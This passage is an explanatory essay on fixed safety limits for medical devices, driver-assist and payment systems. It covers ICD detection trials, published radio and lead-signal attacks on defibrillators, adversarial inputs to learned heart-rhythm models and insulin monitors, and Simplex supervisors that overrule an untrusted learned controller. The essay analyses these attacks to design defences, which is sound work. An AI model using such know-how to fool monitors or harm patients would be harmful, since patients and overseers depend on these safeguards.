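However, the limit applies per episode, not per day or over the device's life. *A Recalcitrant Electrical Storm and Implantable Defibrillator Exhaustion* describes a patient whose arrhythmia kept returning. The ICD delivered 69 shocks for 29 episodes within two hours, then 55 more in 24 minutes, and then its battery ran out. Doctors had to treat the next episodes with an external defibrillator. An ICD normally lasts 5 to 7 years, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators (ICD)*.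 That patient's arrhythmias were real, but a long series of false episodes could drain the battery too and leave a patient without protection.

### How waiting filters out false alarms

Suppose that electrical noise from a muscle makes the device count false beats 200 ms apart for 5 seconds, giving 25 fast intervals. An ICD that needs 18 of 24 intervals to be fast starts charging after 3.6 seconds, while one that needs 30 of 40 never starts. Even the first device can still cancel the shock, because the noise ends several seconds before a full charge is complete and the device then senses a normal rhythm.

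Real arrhythmias also often end by themselves. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in the PainFREE Rx II trial, 34% of the fast ventricular tachycardias in the group assigned to shocks stopped while the ICD was charging. The ICDs had correctly detected a dangerous rhythm in these patients, but it ended within a few more seconds, so they didn't need treatment.

Whether the device re-checks before a shock depends on its settings. Zanker and colleagues note that a doctor can set a shock as "committed", so the device delivers it without checking again. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man with atrial fibrillation whose ICD gave him a 36-joule shock after the fast rhythm had stopped during charging. His doctors found no fault in the device or the lead. The case report links the shock to a range of slower heart rates that the device was only supposed to monitor.

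Waiting does little against a disturbance that continues, such as noise from a broken lead. ICDs have separate noise filters for this, but a filter can also hide a real arrhythmia. Boston Scientific's filter raises the sensing threshold while noise persists. Strong noise can push the threshold above the heart's own signal, and the device then stops counting real beats.

Waiting is also risky, because a patient in fibrillation will usually faint before the shock arrives. The brain can survive a 20-second wait, but fainting on a staircase or while driving is dangerous.

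### Two trials of longer waits and higher thresholds

Until about 2012, doctors generally set ICDs to treat quickly. That year, Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that compared this practice with two alternatives. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had ICDs as a precaution to one of the three approaches, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. One group's devices did not treat rhythms slower than 200 beats a minute, and another group's waited much longer before treating. The table shows the settings, which Zanker and colleagues list, and the main results.

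| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate pacing or shocks | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

Both alternatives cut inappropriate treatment by about three quarters or more, without a significant increase in fainting. There were about half as many deaths in the high-rate group as in the conventional group (16 versus 34), a difference unlikely to be due to chance, though these numbers are small. The reduction in deaths in the delayed group was less certain. Needless treatment could plausibly kill, because pacing can turn a tolerable tachycardia into a worse one and shocks may injure the heart muscle. Boston Scientific funded the trial, which used its devices.

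ADVANCE III, published in 2013, tested a smaller change in 1,902 patients at 94 centres. Half had devices that required 30 of 40 heartbeat intervals to be fast before treating, and the rest had the then standard 18 of 24. At 200 beats a minute, the longer setting adds 3.6 seconds. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) notes that the devices counted intervals of up to 320 ms as fast. Over a median of 12 months, the results per 100 patients per year were as follows.

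| | 18 of 24 | 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 67 | 42 |
| Pacing | 37 | 23 |
| Shocks | 30 | 19 |
| First inappropriate shocks | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Fainting caused by an arrhythmia | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Deaths | 6.3 | 5.5 |

In ADVANCE III, waiting a few extra seconds cut the rate of first inappropriate shocks by more than half. Patients in the longer-wait group also had fewer hospitalisations, at 42.1 per 100 patients per year against 51.7. The difference in deaths could easily be chance, so the trial does not confirm the survival benefit seen in MADIT-RIT, perhaps because it used shorter delays.

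The difference in fainting was not statistically significant, but that is limited reassurance because the data are compatible with anything from 24% less fainting to more than three times as much. If the measured rates are right, setting 100 patients' devices to wait longer prevents about 6.5 first inappropriate shocks a year and causes 1.2 more faints. Many patients would accept that trade-off, though one who drives a bus might not.

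Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist, defended this trade-off in an editorial on MADIT-RIT. Stuart's *AHA*, a report on the trial's presentation to the American Heart Association, quotes his advice that doctors wait for certainty before treating. Wilkoff conceded that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected patients to live longer overall.

These results concern accidental errors, and the two strategies would work differently against an attacker. A higher rate threshold filters out many natural rhythms because they rarely go above 200 beats a minute, but an attacker who can fake a signal can choose its rate. A longer wait forces the attacker to keep the signal going. A timer in seconds does this better than a count of beats, because a faster signal completes the count sooner. Thirty intervals take 9 seconds at 300 ms each but only 6 seconds at 200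 ms each.

### Current settings and inappropriate shocks

Stiles and colleagues turned the trial results into settings for each manufacturer. For patients with no previous ventricular tachycardia, they recommend detecting an arrhythmia after 30 of 40 intervals at 188 beats a minute in Medtronic's devices. For Boston Scientific's, they recommend either a 12-second timer at 185 beats a minute with a 5-second timer at 250, or a 2.5-second timer at 200. They also advise turning off a feature that treats a rhythm that lasts long enough, regardless of the shape and regularity tests. *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) still uses this guidance as its reference.

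The 2019 version exists partly because some patients came to harm with devices set according to the 2015 version. Stiles and colleagues warn that in one manufacturer's ICDs, a tachycardia that hovers between two rate ranges may add beats to both counts and take twice as long to detect. They adjusted the settings but kept the longer waits, arguing that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. Doctors record a failure to treat in detail, but a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it. The argument is fair, but a trial with a few hundred patients in each group can miss rare failures to treat.

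Inappropriate treatment is now less common but still occurs. Before these changes, 8 to 40% of patients received inappropriate shocks, according to the American College of Cardiology. *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation* reports that fewer than 10% of patients a year now receive inappropriate treatment of any kind, and that 8% did in its own cohort. Medtronic advertises one-year shock rates of 2.5% for ICDs with a lead in one chamber and 1.5% for those with leads in two or three. A registry described in *The Defibrillation Conundrum* included more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings.

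Children are more likely than adults to get inappropriate shocks, partly because their hearts naturally beat faster. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, 22% of patients had at least one inappropriate shock. The rate dropped sharply after doctors adopted longer waits and higher thresholds in 2013 and 2014.

Boersma and colleagues found that 7.1% of patients with the lead under the breastbone had an inappropriate shock within a year, even though the standard setting was 30 of 40 intervals. In 40.5% of the episodes, the device had responded to signals from outside the heart. In another 31.1%, it had counted the electrical activity of the atria as ventricular beats. Longer counting does not prevent these errors if the unwanted signal continues, and signals from outside the heart can cause an ICD to give a shock when the heart's rhythm is normal.

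### Why neither a shock nor waiting is safe by default

When a car's sensors leave it unclear whether a pedestrian is there, braking is usually the conservative action, but an ICD has no equivalent. A needless shock hurts, can leave lasting anxiety and may injure the heart. Withholding a shock is fatal within minutes if the patient is in fibrillation and nobody else intervenes, but harmless if the patient has a tachycardia that is about to stop.

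The rule for acting on a probability gives very different thresholds for these cases. If missing fibrillation is 1,000 times as bad as a needless shock, the device should shock once the chance of fibrillation exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a tachycardia will end in 5 seconds, missing the treatment does almost no harm, so the threshold is close to 100%. The device waits because it can't yet distinguish these cases. A few seconds of delay do little harm compared with a missed shock, and they often show which one is present. Pacing is a useful intermediate option because it can end many tachycardias painlessly, though it occasionally makes them worse.

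Missed treatment appears to be rare, but it is hard to count. Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017) note that better technology has made reports of ICDs failing to treat life-threatening arrhythmias uncommon this century, but such reports may not include patients who die suddenly. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* cites post-mortem examinations of every sudden death in one American county over three years. Among those with ICDs, the most common cause of death was failure to sense fibrillation. The same article describes one patient whose first device failed to sense fibrillation through a lead that worked well with another manufacturer's device. Voltages in fibrillation are small and uneven, so a device may miss enough beats for the count to fall short, and longer counts give it more opportunities to miss them.

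### How far learned models have entered ICDs

Current ICDs use fixed rules to decide whether to shock, even though the stored normal beat comes from the individual patient. No manufacturer appears to have sold, or tested in patients, an ICD in which a trained neural network makes the final decision to shock.

Researchers have shown that such a network could fit. A 2022 contest in TinyML, the field of running machine learning on very small computers, asked teams to detect dangerous ventricular arrhythmias on a low-power microcontroller. The organisers gave more than 150 teams over 38,000 five-second recordings from inside the hearts of 90 patients, and judged entries on accuracy, speed and memory use. The contest did not test how the models would perform over years in a patient.

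Newell, Callaway and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Machine Learning to Improve Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Detection Algorithms*, tried to separate needed from needless treatments using signals that ICDs had stored. Cardiologists judged 42 of the 54 treatments appropriate and 12 inappropriate. Using the last ten intervals before treatment, one statistical method made two mistakes, both of which would have withheld a treatment the patient needed. A simpler method made three mistakes but was less dangerous, because all three were needless treatments.

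The study is too small to establish an error rate, and the team tested the methods on the same cases it had used to fit them. The ICD had delivered treatment in every case, so the data could not show whether a learned model would catch arrhythmias that current devices miss.

Research on external defibrillators is further along, although their task is different. Brown, Conway and colleagues (2022), in *Role of artificial intelligence in defibrillators*, describe a neural network that correctly identified 99.6% of rhythms needing a shock and 98.7% of those that did not. A bystander attaches an external defibrillator to someone who has already collapsed, whereas an implant monitors a mostly healthy rhythm all day. If an implant ran that network on every 5-second stretch, it would make 17,280 decisions a day, and an error rate of 1.3% would produce about 225 false alarms. Running the network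 only after the implant had counted enough fast beats would avoid most of these. Brown and colleagues also note that researchers had run these models on ordinary computers, and that defibrillators have limited processing power.

The learned models that filter false alerts for clinics run outside the implant. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, which US regulators cleared in 2021, checks recordings from implanted heart monitors after they reach the company's servers. A patient's implant contains no copy of that model to extract. A mistake by the model can hide a recording from a doctor or waste the doctor's time, but it cannot directly cause or cancel a shock.

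### Reaching the device or its leads

One of the two broad routes for attacking an ICD is the radio link that doctors use to read its data and change its settings. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues used an oscilloscope and a programmable radio to study an ICD that had gone on sale five years earlier and was not implanted in a patient. From a distance of centimetres, they could read patient data, turn treatments off and command a shock of the kind doctors use to test the device. In 2019, US regulators warned that the radio link in many Medtronic ICDs still had no encryption and did not check who was sending commands, though they knew of no patient who had been harmed.

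Waiting and re-checking don't protect against this kind of access, because an attacker who can change the settings can remove the wait, and one who can turn off treatment doesn't need to fool the detector. Protection has to come from authenticating commands and setting limits that a radio command cannot change.

The other route is to create a false signal in the leads, which act as antennas. Denis Foo Kune and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Talk* (2013), using radio transmissions of less than 10 watts. From 1 to 2 m away in open air, they could stop devices from pacing and make them deliver shocks. When they put the devices and leads in salt water, which imitates the body better, the distance fell to less than 5 cm, so an attacker would have to hold a transmitter almost against the patient's chest.

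Waiting makes it even harder for an attacker to force a shock, because the signal has to continue through the count and usually through charging and the final check as well. With the settings in the earlier example, an attacker would have to keep up the signal for roughly 12 to 19 seconds from within a few centimetres of a patient who may be moving. Signals from the body's own muscles can last that long because they don't depend on anyone staying nearby.

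Suppressing a shock this way is even less practical, because the attacker has to interfere during an arrhythmia, and arrhythmias are rare. In the registry that Boersma and colleagues analysed, 7.3% of patients needed treatment in the first year. An attack on emergency braking is easier to arrange, since drivers meet pedestrians every day and the attacker can choose where to put a pattern. Nobody can predict when a particular heart will go into fibrillation. Turning off treatment by radio avoids this difficulty because the attacker can do it months in advance.

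Extracting the detector from a current ICD would help an attacker little with either attack. Manufacturers and medical societies publish the main rules and many of the thresholds. A copy from another device would not include the patient's settings or the stored example of the patient's normal heartbeat, and an attacker trying to force a shock does not need to match that heartbeat.

Extracting an implant's detector would be more useful to an attacker if the detector were a learned model. In 2020, Xintian Han and colleagues showed that small, smooth changes to a digital heart tracing could make a neural network misread the rhythm, although cardiologists could not see the difference. With a copy of an implant's network, an attacker could search for a weaker signal that has the same effect as a strong one, or for one that makes fibrillation look harmless. The signal would still have to reach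 the leads through the body and combine with heartbeats whose timing the attacker does not control. It would also have to work on a patient whose recordings the attacker has probably never seen.

A manufacturer could limit the damage by giving a learned model the same role as today's shape and regularity tests. The model could then withhold treatment only below about 230 beats a minute, and the device would treat faster rhythms regardless of the model's output. If the model also could not start a shock without the usual count of fast beats, an attacker who fooled it could not force a shock on a patient whose sensed rhythm was slow. The attacker could still make it withhold treatment for a tachycardia below about 230 beats a minute, which some patients tolerate for a while and others do not.

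## Fixed limits that the model cannot override

An ICD could be built to treat every rhythm above about 230 beats a minute, regardless of its learned model's output. That rule would be a limit outside the model. Engineers have long used such limits to control parts of a system they cannot fully check, including human pilots. The simplest is an action limit, a fixed cap on the size, duration or frequency of an action. A more flexible design uses a supervisor, a simple and separately verified program that can overrule a complex controller. The supervisor takes over only when the controller's next command would put the system in a state it could not safely recover from.

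### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a supervisor that switches between them. Engineers had often tried to gain reliability by building several different versions of a program, but a simple, dependable core matters more. According to Foo's slides, also called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha found that splitting the effort among versions can make a system either more or less reliable.

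Sha later illustrated the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast but unverified sorter, which could be a program or even a person, may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

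Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's supervisor checks only whether the simple controller could still control the machine after the command. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, but the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler backup can handle. Boeing based the backup on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

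The US Air Force put a similar automatic supervisor over pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student who passed out in a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to pull up. The supervisor rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

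### The switching rule

Let x be the state of the system, such as a car's position and speed, and u a command. The next state is F(x, u). Let A be the set of allowed states, in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The recoverable set R is smaller:

R = {x : starting from x, the simple controller keeps the system in A forever}

At each step the supervisor applies this rule, in which u_model is the complex controller's command and u_safe(x) is the simple controller's:

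if F(x, u_model) is in R, apply u_model; otherwise apply u_safe(x)

For a car driving towards a wall, A contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 mph, which is still in A but not in R. If the car's distance from the wall is d, its speed is v and it can brake at b, it is in R when

d ≥ v² / (2b)

Suppose a car is 40 m from a wall at 80 km/h and can brake at 0.7 g, and a supervisor checks the model's command every 0.1 seconds. A fooled model commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one step the car would be 37.8 m from the wall and need 36.6 m to stop, so the supervisor allows the command. After a second step it would be 35.5 m away and need 37.3 m, so the supervisor brakes instead. The car stops about 1.2 m from the wall.

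Designers often simplify the calculation by shrinking R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long one step lasts. For this car, the margin would be about 2.2 m. The supervisor switches as soon as the current state leaves the smaller set.

A system that hands control from the model to a simple controller also needs a rule for switching back. If it switched back immediately while the model was still being fooled, the car could alternate between accelerating and braking. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the simple controller has stabilised the vehicle. A longer wait prevents the alternation but makes each needless takeover last longer.

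### Why knowing the weights does not help

Suppose the system starts in R. The supervisor accepts the model's command only if the next state will be in R. If it rejects the command, the simple controller keeps the system in R, by the definition of R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R.

This proof covers every command the model could output, however the model produced it, so it holds even if an attacker with the weights can make the model output anything. The switching rule is also no weaker if the attacker knows it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they change the model.

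*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied the design to a small electricity grid in which a neural network controlled the voltage. In a detailed simulation, the grid stayed safe under adversarial attacks. This result follows from the proof's assumptions, so the experiment mainly tests whether those assumptions held and the software worked.

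The attacker can still make the simple controller take over. If that controller brakes, a fooled model can stop the car on a clear road, which is a false action even though the car never leaves R. Repeated false interventions may also lead people to switch the supervisor off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough. The F-16 system's developers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They considered a pull-up unobtrusive only if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

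### What the guarantee assumes

The supervisor needs accurate data about the true state. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the camera model and the supervisor relies on the same model, it will calculate that the road is empty and accept every command. Emergency braking is the clearest case of this problem, because the model's job is to detect the pedestrian. The supervisor therefore needs an independent way to detect pedestrians, which brings back all the problems of redundant sensors. The F-16 system has an easier task because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

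A supervisor can allow for measurements that are flagged as unreliable. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, worked with small test cars that had been colliding because a camera system misjudged their locations. Crenshaw improved the system until it located cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and made it report its confidence so that a car would stop if its location was uncertain. This works for glare or a blocked view, but not for an attack that makes the system report a wrong location with high confidence.

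A cap on each action gives little protection without a cap on the total. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a vane on the nose indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. The function relied on one sensor at a time, and Lala (2019) identifies the vane as a single point of failure. Each activation could move the tail surface by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds, but the function could activate again if the vane still gave a high reading. False readings set it off repeatedly before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

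The supervisor's model of the physics must also be right. In the wall example, the supervisor started braking with 37.8 m left, a distance calculated for braking at 0.7 g. If a wet road allowed only 0.4 g, the car would hit the wall at about 52 km/h. Designers can plan for the worst plausible road, but this makes R smaller, so the supervisor intervenes more often on dry roads.

Finally, a safe action has to exist. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane's fallback may be to fly in circles, because it cannot stop in the air. If a child steps out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 80 km/h, the car is outside R before the supervisor can act. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule can only be as good as the designers' description of the recoverable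 set, which is hard to calculate for complex systems.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid some of that work by checking the fallback's plan while the system runs. If the new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. They proved that this prevents collisions among simulated F-16s even when the neural networks that supply the plans make mistakes. The proof holds only if the positions are accurate and the model of flight is correct.

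These limits also depend on the supervisor continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against an operating-system crash that also stops the supervisor. An attacker who breaks into a shared computer could stop the supervisor deliberately. Sha suggests putting the simple controller in a separate hardware circuit, where an operating-system fault cannot affect it.

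### openpilot's limits on acceleration and steering

openpilot has a simpler limit that does not depend on what is on the road. The computer running its neural network sends commands to the car through a separate device called the panda, which has its own safety code. Chen and colleagues give the permitted range as +2 to −3.5 m/s², or about 0.2 g of acceleration and 0.36 g of braking. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the developer, comma.ai, tells users that they can change the neural network freely because none of these protections depends on it.

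Suppose an attacker forces the strongest permitted command on a car doing 80 km/h. The speed changes by the acceleration times the duration.

| Forced command | Speed after 1 second | Speed after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration (+2 m/s²) | 87 km/h | 102 km/h |
| Full braking (−3.5 m/s²) | 67 km/h | 42 km/h |

A drop of 38 km/h in three seconds is alarming, but the cap makes a collision from behind much less likely. If a driver following one second behind reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g, the 22 m gap shrinks by only about 4 m. Without the cap, if the car in front brakes at 0.7 g for no reason, the same driver hits it at about 20 km/h. With the cap, the following driver could take nearly 2.5 seconds to react and still avoid a collision.

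Forced acceleration leaves more time, but the cap works only if the driver of the affected car is paying attention and brakes. A car that starts 20 m behind another at the same speed would hit it after 4.5 seconds, at a closing speed of 32 km/h, unless the driver brakes at 0.7 g within about 3.9 seconds.

The steering limit gives the driver much less time. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, the strongest permitted steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, so it would cross the line before an average driver could reach the brake. A driver already holding the wheel may react faster. The company says the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to respond, but these limits achieve that only if the driver is alert and crossing the line is not itself dangerous.

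comma.ai's reasoning is that in a system the driver must supervise, "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is reasonable for cruise control, which leaves emergencies to the driver and the car's own emergency brake. It does not make doing nothing safe when a lorry has stopped ahead. In Chen's simulations of false distances, the command checks added little to what a driver could prevent alone, because the attack kept the car from slowing down in time, and maintaining speed is a perfectly legal command.

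The car's owner could remove the limits, since openpilot's code is public. comma.ai requires modified versions that change the safety code to pass its full set of tests, and threatens to ban violators from its servers. Someone who puts a pattern beside the road can't change the code, so they have to work within whatever limits the panda enforces.

### From a glucose reading to a dose of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose in their blood. Too much can cause unconsciousness, seizures or death within hours, while too little lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. Automated insulin systems have to avoid giving too much or too little at any hour.

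Most insulin pumps are worn on the body, not implanted. A sensor under the skin typically sends a glucose reading every five minutes, and a controller uses recent readings to predict glucose levels. It increases the dose if it predicts a high level and reduces or suspends delivery if it predicts a low one. The controller also tracks active insulin, which the pump has delivered but which has not finished working, so that it does not treat the same high reading twice. Some systems, including the Omnipod 5, run this algorithm on the pump itself. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the Omnipod 5's algorithm in December (FDA, 2025).

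An insulin pump's controller sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, often while the patient is asleep. No clinic could review all of these decisions, and the connection may fail at any time. Latency is no reason to keep the decision on the device, because five minutes is enough for 1,500 network round trips of 200 ms. Most systems still expect the user to enter meals and approve the doses for them, which are the largest. This allows a tighter cap on what the pump can give by itself.

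The Omnipod 5 insulin pump switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of device clearances. In that mode, it delivers no more than the programmed basal insulin, the steady background dose the body needs between meals. An attacker who jams the sensor therefore cannot cause an overdose through automatic corrections, though glucose may rise too high. Plausible false readings are more dangerous because they never trigger the limited mode.

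### How far a capped overdose could lower glucose

Insulin already in the body resembles a car's speed, in that it keeps acting after the controller has stopped. A supervisor would therefore have to ask where glucose will end up if the pump gives no further corrections. Let G be the current glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), I the active insulin beyond the background need, and S the amount by which one unit lowers glucose. A new dose D keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above if

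D ≤ (G − 70)/S − I

This leaves out food, exercise and the liver, which releases glucose when levels fall. For an adult with a glucose of 120 mg/dL, an S of 50 and no extra active insulin, the limit is 1 unit. Unlike a fixed cap, this limit depends on the sensor reading. If an attacker makes the sensor report 300, the formula permits 4.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 230 mg/dL.

| Largest extra dose | Possible fall in glucose | Result from a true value of 120 mg/dL |
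|---|---|---|
| 4.6 units (formula with the false reading) | 230 mg/dL | Life-threatening |
| 2 units | 100 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL, life-threatening |
| 1 unit | 50 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL, borderline low |

No single cap on insulin doses suits everyone, because one unit might lower a small child's glucose by 150 mg/dL and an insulin-resistant adult's by 20. Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used controller, limits an automatic correction to 6 units and gives at most one an hour. In an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 6 units could lower it by 300 mg/dL, so the fixed maximum alone would not prevent serious harm. The controller's own calculation normally keeps doses far smaller, but it depends on the glucose reading.

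A cap on each dose is also inadequate if the pump can dose every five minutes, because 1 unit each time adds up to 12 units an hour. Capping active insulin reduces this risk, but the pump can still replace insulin as it wears off. If insulin works for four hours and its remaining effect declines steadily, a cap of 1 active unit allows about half a unit an hour. That could lower glucose by a further 25 mg/dL every hour that the false readings continue.

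Suspension helps once the readings are accurate again. If the adult normally gets 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, stopping it for two hours withholds 1.6 units and eventually offsets up to 80 mg/dL of the fall. A short attack that caused a 2-unit overdose might then do little lasting harm, although glucose could still dip before the suspension took effect. If the attack continued all night, the false readings would not trigger a suspension.

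### False readings and safety monitors

An attacker hardly needs an extracted model to cause an insulin overdose, because most commercial controllers use formulas that engineers designed and deliver more insulin in response to any convincing high reading. It is harder to feed the controller a false reading, which requires tampering with the sensor or breaking the security of its radio link. Readings can also be wrong without an attack. The painkiller paracetamol raised the readings of some older glucose sensors, and lying on a sensor can lower them.

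Researchers have tested monitors that check for dangerous combinations, such as a high dose when glucose is already falling. In 2021, Xugui Zhou and colleagues injected faults into two simulated insulin systems and added a monitor with rules tuned to each patient. The monitor prevented 54% of the hazards. Its prediction score, which is lowered by both false alarms and missed hazards, was up to 1.4 times that of simpler monitors. Because nearly half the hazards still occurred, a monitor like this can supplement a dose cap but cannot replace it.

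Crafted inputs can also cause errors in a learned monitor. In 2022, Zhou, Maxfield Kouzel and Homa Alemzadeh used gradients to craft small changes to the data that such monitors receive. Training the monitors with medical rules about unsafe doses reduced the resulting errors by up to 54.2% on average. Because some errors remained, the last limit should be simple enough to work without training.

The FDA has regulated these controllers as a separate class since it authorised Control-IQ in 2019. At the time, MobiHealthNews reported the agency's warning that wrong doses could still result from miscalculation, lost communication or security flaws, and could leave glucose too low or too high. FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) sets out what manufacturers must do. They have to:

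- authenticate connected devices and protect the data passing between them
- accept readings only from approved types of sensor and send commands only to approved types of pump, unless the FDA allows an alternative
- keep treatment safe when communication fails or when data falls outside the specified bounds
- record commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- provide a way to update the software.

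The rule sets no maximum dose and does not mention tests with crafted readings. A check for out-of-range data would reject a glucose value of 5,000 but accept a false reading of 300. Authentication is therefore the main barrier to attacks that use only normal-looking values. The logs would help investigators afterwards if they had an independent measurement to compare with the recorded one.

Caps, like an ICD's settings, must also be protected from attackers. In 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could change the settings of certain older Medtronic insulin pumps by radio, and Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update.

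### Brain stimulators

An implanted brain stimulator sends small electrical pulses through wires in the brain. In February 2025, the FDA approved a Medtronic system for Parkinson's disease that adjusts the current by comparing the strength of a particular brain rhythm with set thresholds. A clinician chooses the highest and lowest current the system may use, so someone who could falsify the brain signal could push the current to either limit but not past it. Reaching that signal inside the skull would be at least as hard as reaching the leads of an implanted defibrillator.

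The clinician's range does more to protect the patient than the general limit against tissue damage. Doctors commonly limit each pulse to 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre of electrode. For a standard contact of 0.06 cm² and a pulse of 60 microseconds, that allows 30 milliamperes, about ten times a typical setting. Much smaller currents can cause muscle contractions or slurred speech.

The lower limit also matters because severe symptoms can return if stimulation stops suddenly, which is dangerous for some patients. With a minimum current, a false signal can weaken the treatment but cannot turn it off.

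### Suppressed actions and caps that are too tight

A minimum of this kind limits suppression, which a maximum cannot do. Some older Medtronic insulin pumps also had a minimum. They suspended insulin when glucose readings were low, but resumed the basal dose after two hours. This limited how long a false low reading could withhold insulin, but a patient whose glucose was still low would receive insulin despite the risk. FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin, and FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers a Medtronic algorithm of this type that acts on predicted low glucose. Such a controller cannot raise the dose above the programmed rate, so the main danger from false readings is that it withholds insulin for too long.

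A fixed minimum works for treatments that a patient needs continuously. Emergency braking has no useful minimum, because a car should not brake at all for most of a journey. The car needs reliable detection to start braking at the right time, so a cap on braking force does not stop an attacker from preventing braking by hiding a pedestrian from the detector.

The cap on braking can make a real emergency worse. At openpilot's limit of 3.5 m/s², a car needs about 71 m to stop from 80 km/h, roughly twice as far as at 0.7 g. ManualsOnline's *2007 DTS* (2007), an owner's manual for a Cadillac, describes cruise control limited to 0.25 g and warns that it will not brake hard, stop the car or respond to pedestrians. These limits were acceptable for a comfort feature but would be unacceptable for an emergency brake.

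A tight dose cap causes a similar problem more slowly. An adult with a glucose of 350 mg/dL who needs 4.8 units of insulin to bring it down to 110 would wait about five hours for the full dose if the pump could give only 1 unit an hour. The patient can approve a larger dose if awake, as a driver can press the brake harder than openpilot is allowed to. When nobody can respond, the designer has to allow the device enough force or insulin for the worst real emergency, and an attacker who fools the device can make it use just as much.

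## Payment blocking: choosing actions that can be undone

Nobody can take back an emergency stop or an overdose of insulin, but a bank can reverse many of its mistakes. If it wrongly declines a card, the customer can try again a minute later. If it holds a suspicious transfer, it can still release the money or send it back. The main exception is approving an instant transfer, which is often permanent. A bank that cannot fully trust its fraud model can therefore limit the harm by choosing actions that are easy to undo.

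### From request to answer

When a customer taps a card to pay €80, the shop's terminal sends the request to the shop's bank. That bank passes it through a card network, such as Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. On the way, the network's model estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence Pro* describes the result as a single score that helps the issuing bank approve or decline the payment. The issuing bank also applies its own rules and checks the balance. The customer usually waits a second or two for the answer.

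Under the European Union regulation, before a customer authorises an instant transfer in euros, their bank compares the name they typed with the name on the recipient's account and warns them of a mismatch. The customer may ignore the warning. The ten-second limit for the transfer starts when the bank receives the order and covers the work of both banks.

| Step | Time allowed | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
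| Card network scores the payment | Under 50 ms for Mastercard's newer model | Network's servers |
| Issuing bank approves or declines the card | The rest of a second or two | Bank's servers |
| Customer's bank checks the recipient's name | Before the customer authorises the transfer | Both banks' servers |
| Customer's bank checks the transfer, reserves the money and sends it | Immediately | Bank's servers |
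| Recipient's bank credits the money and confirms | Within 10 seconds of the order | Recipient's bank's servers |
| Customer's bank restores the account if no confirmation arrives | Immediately after the 10 seconds | Bank's servers |

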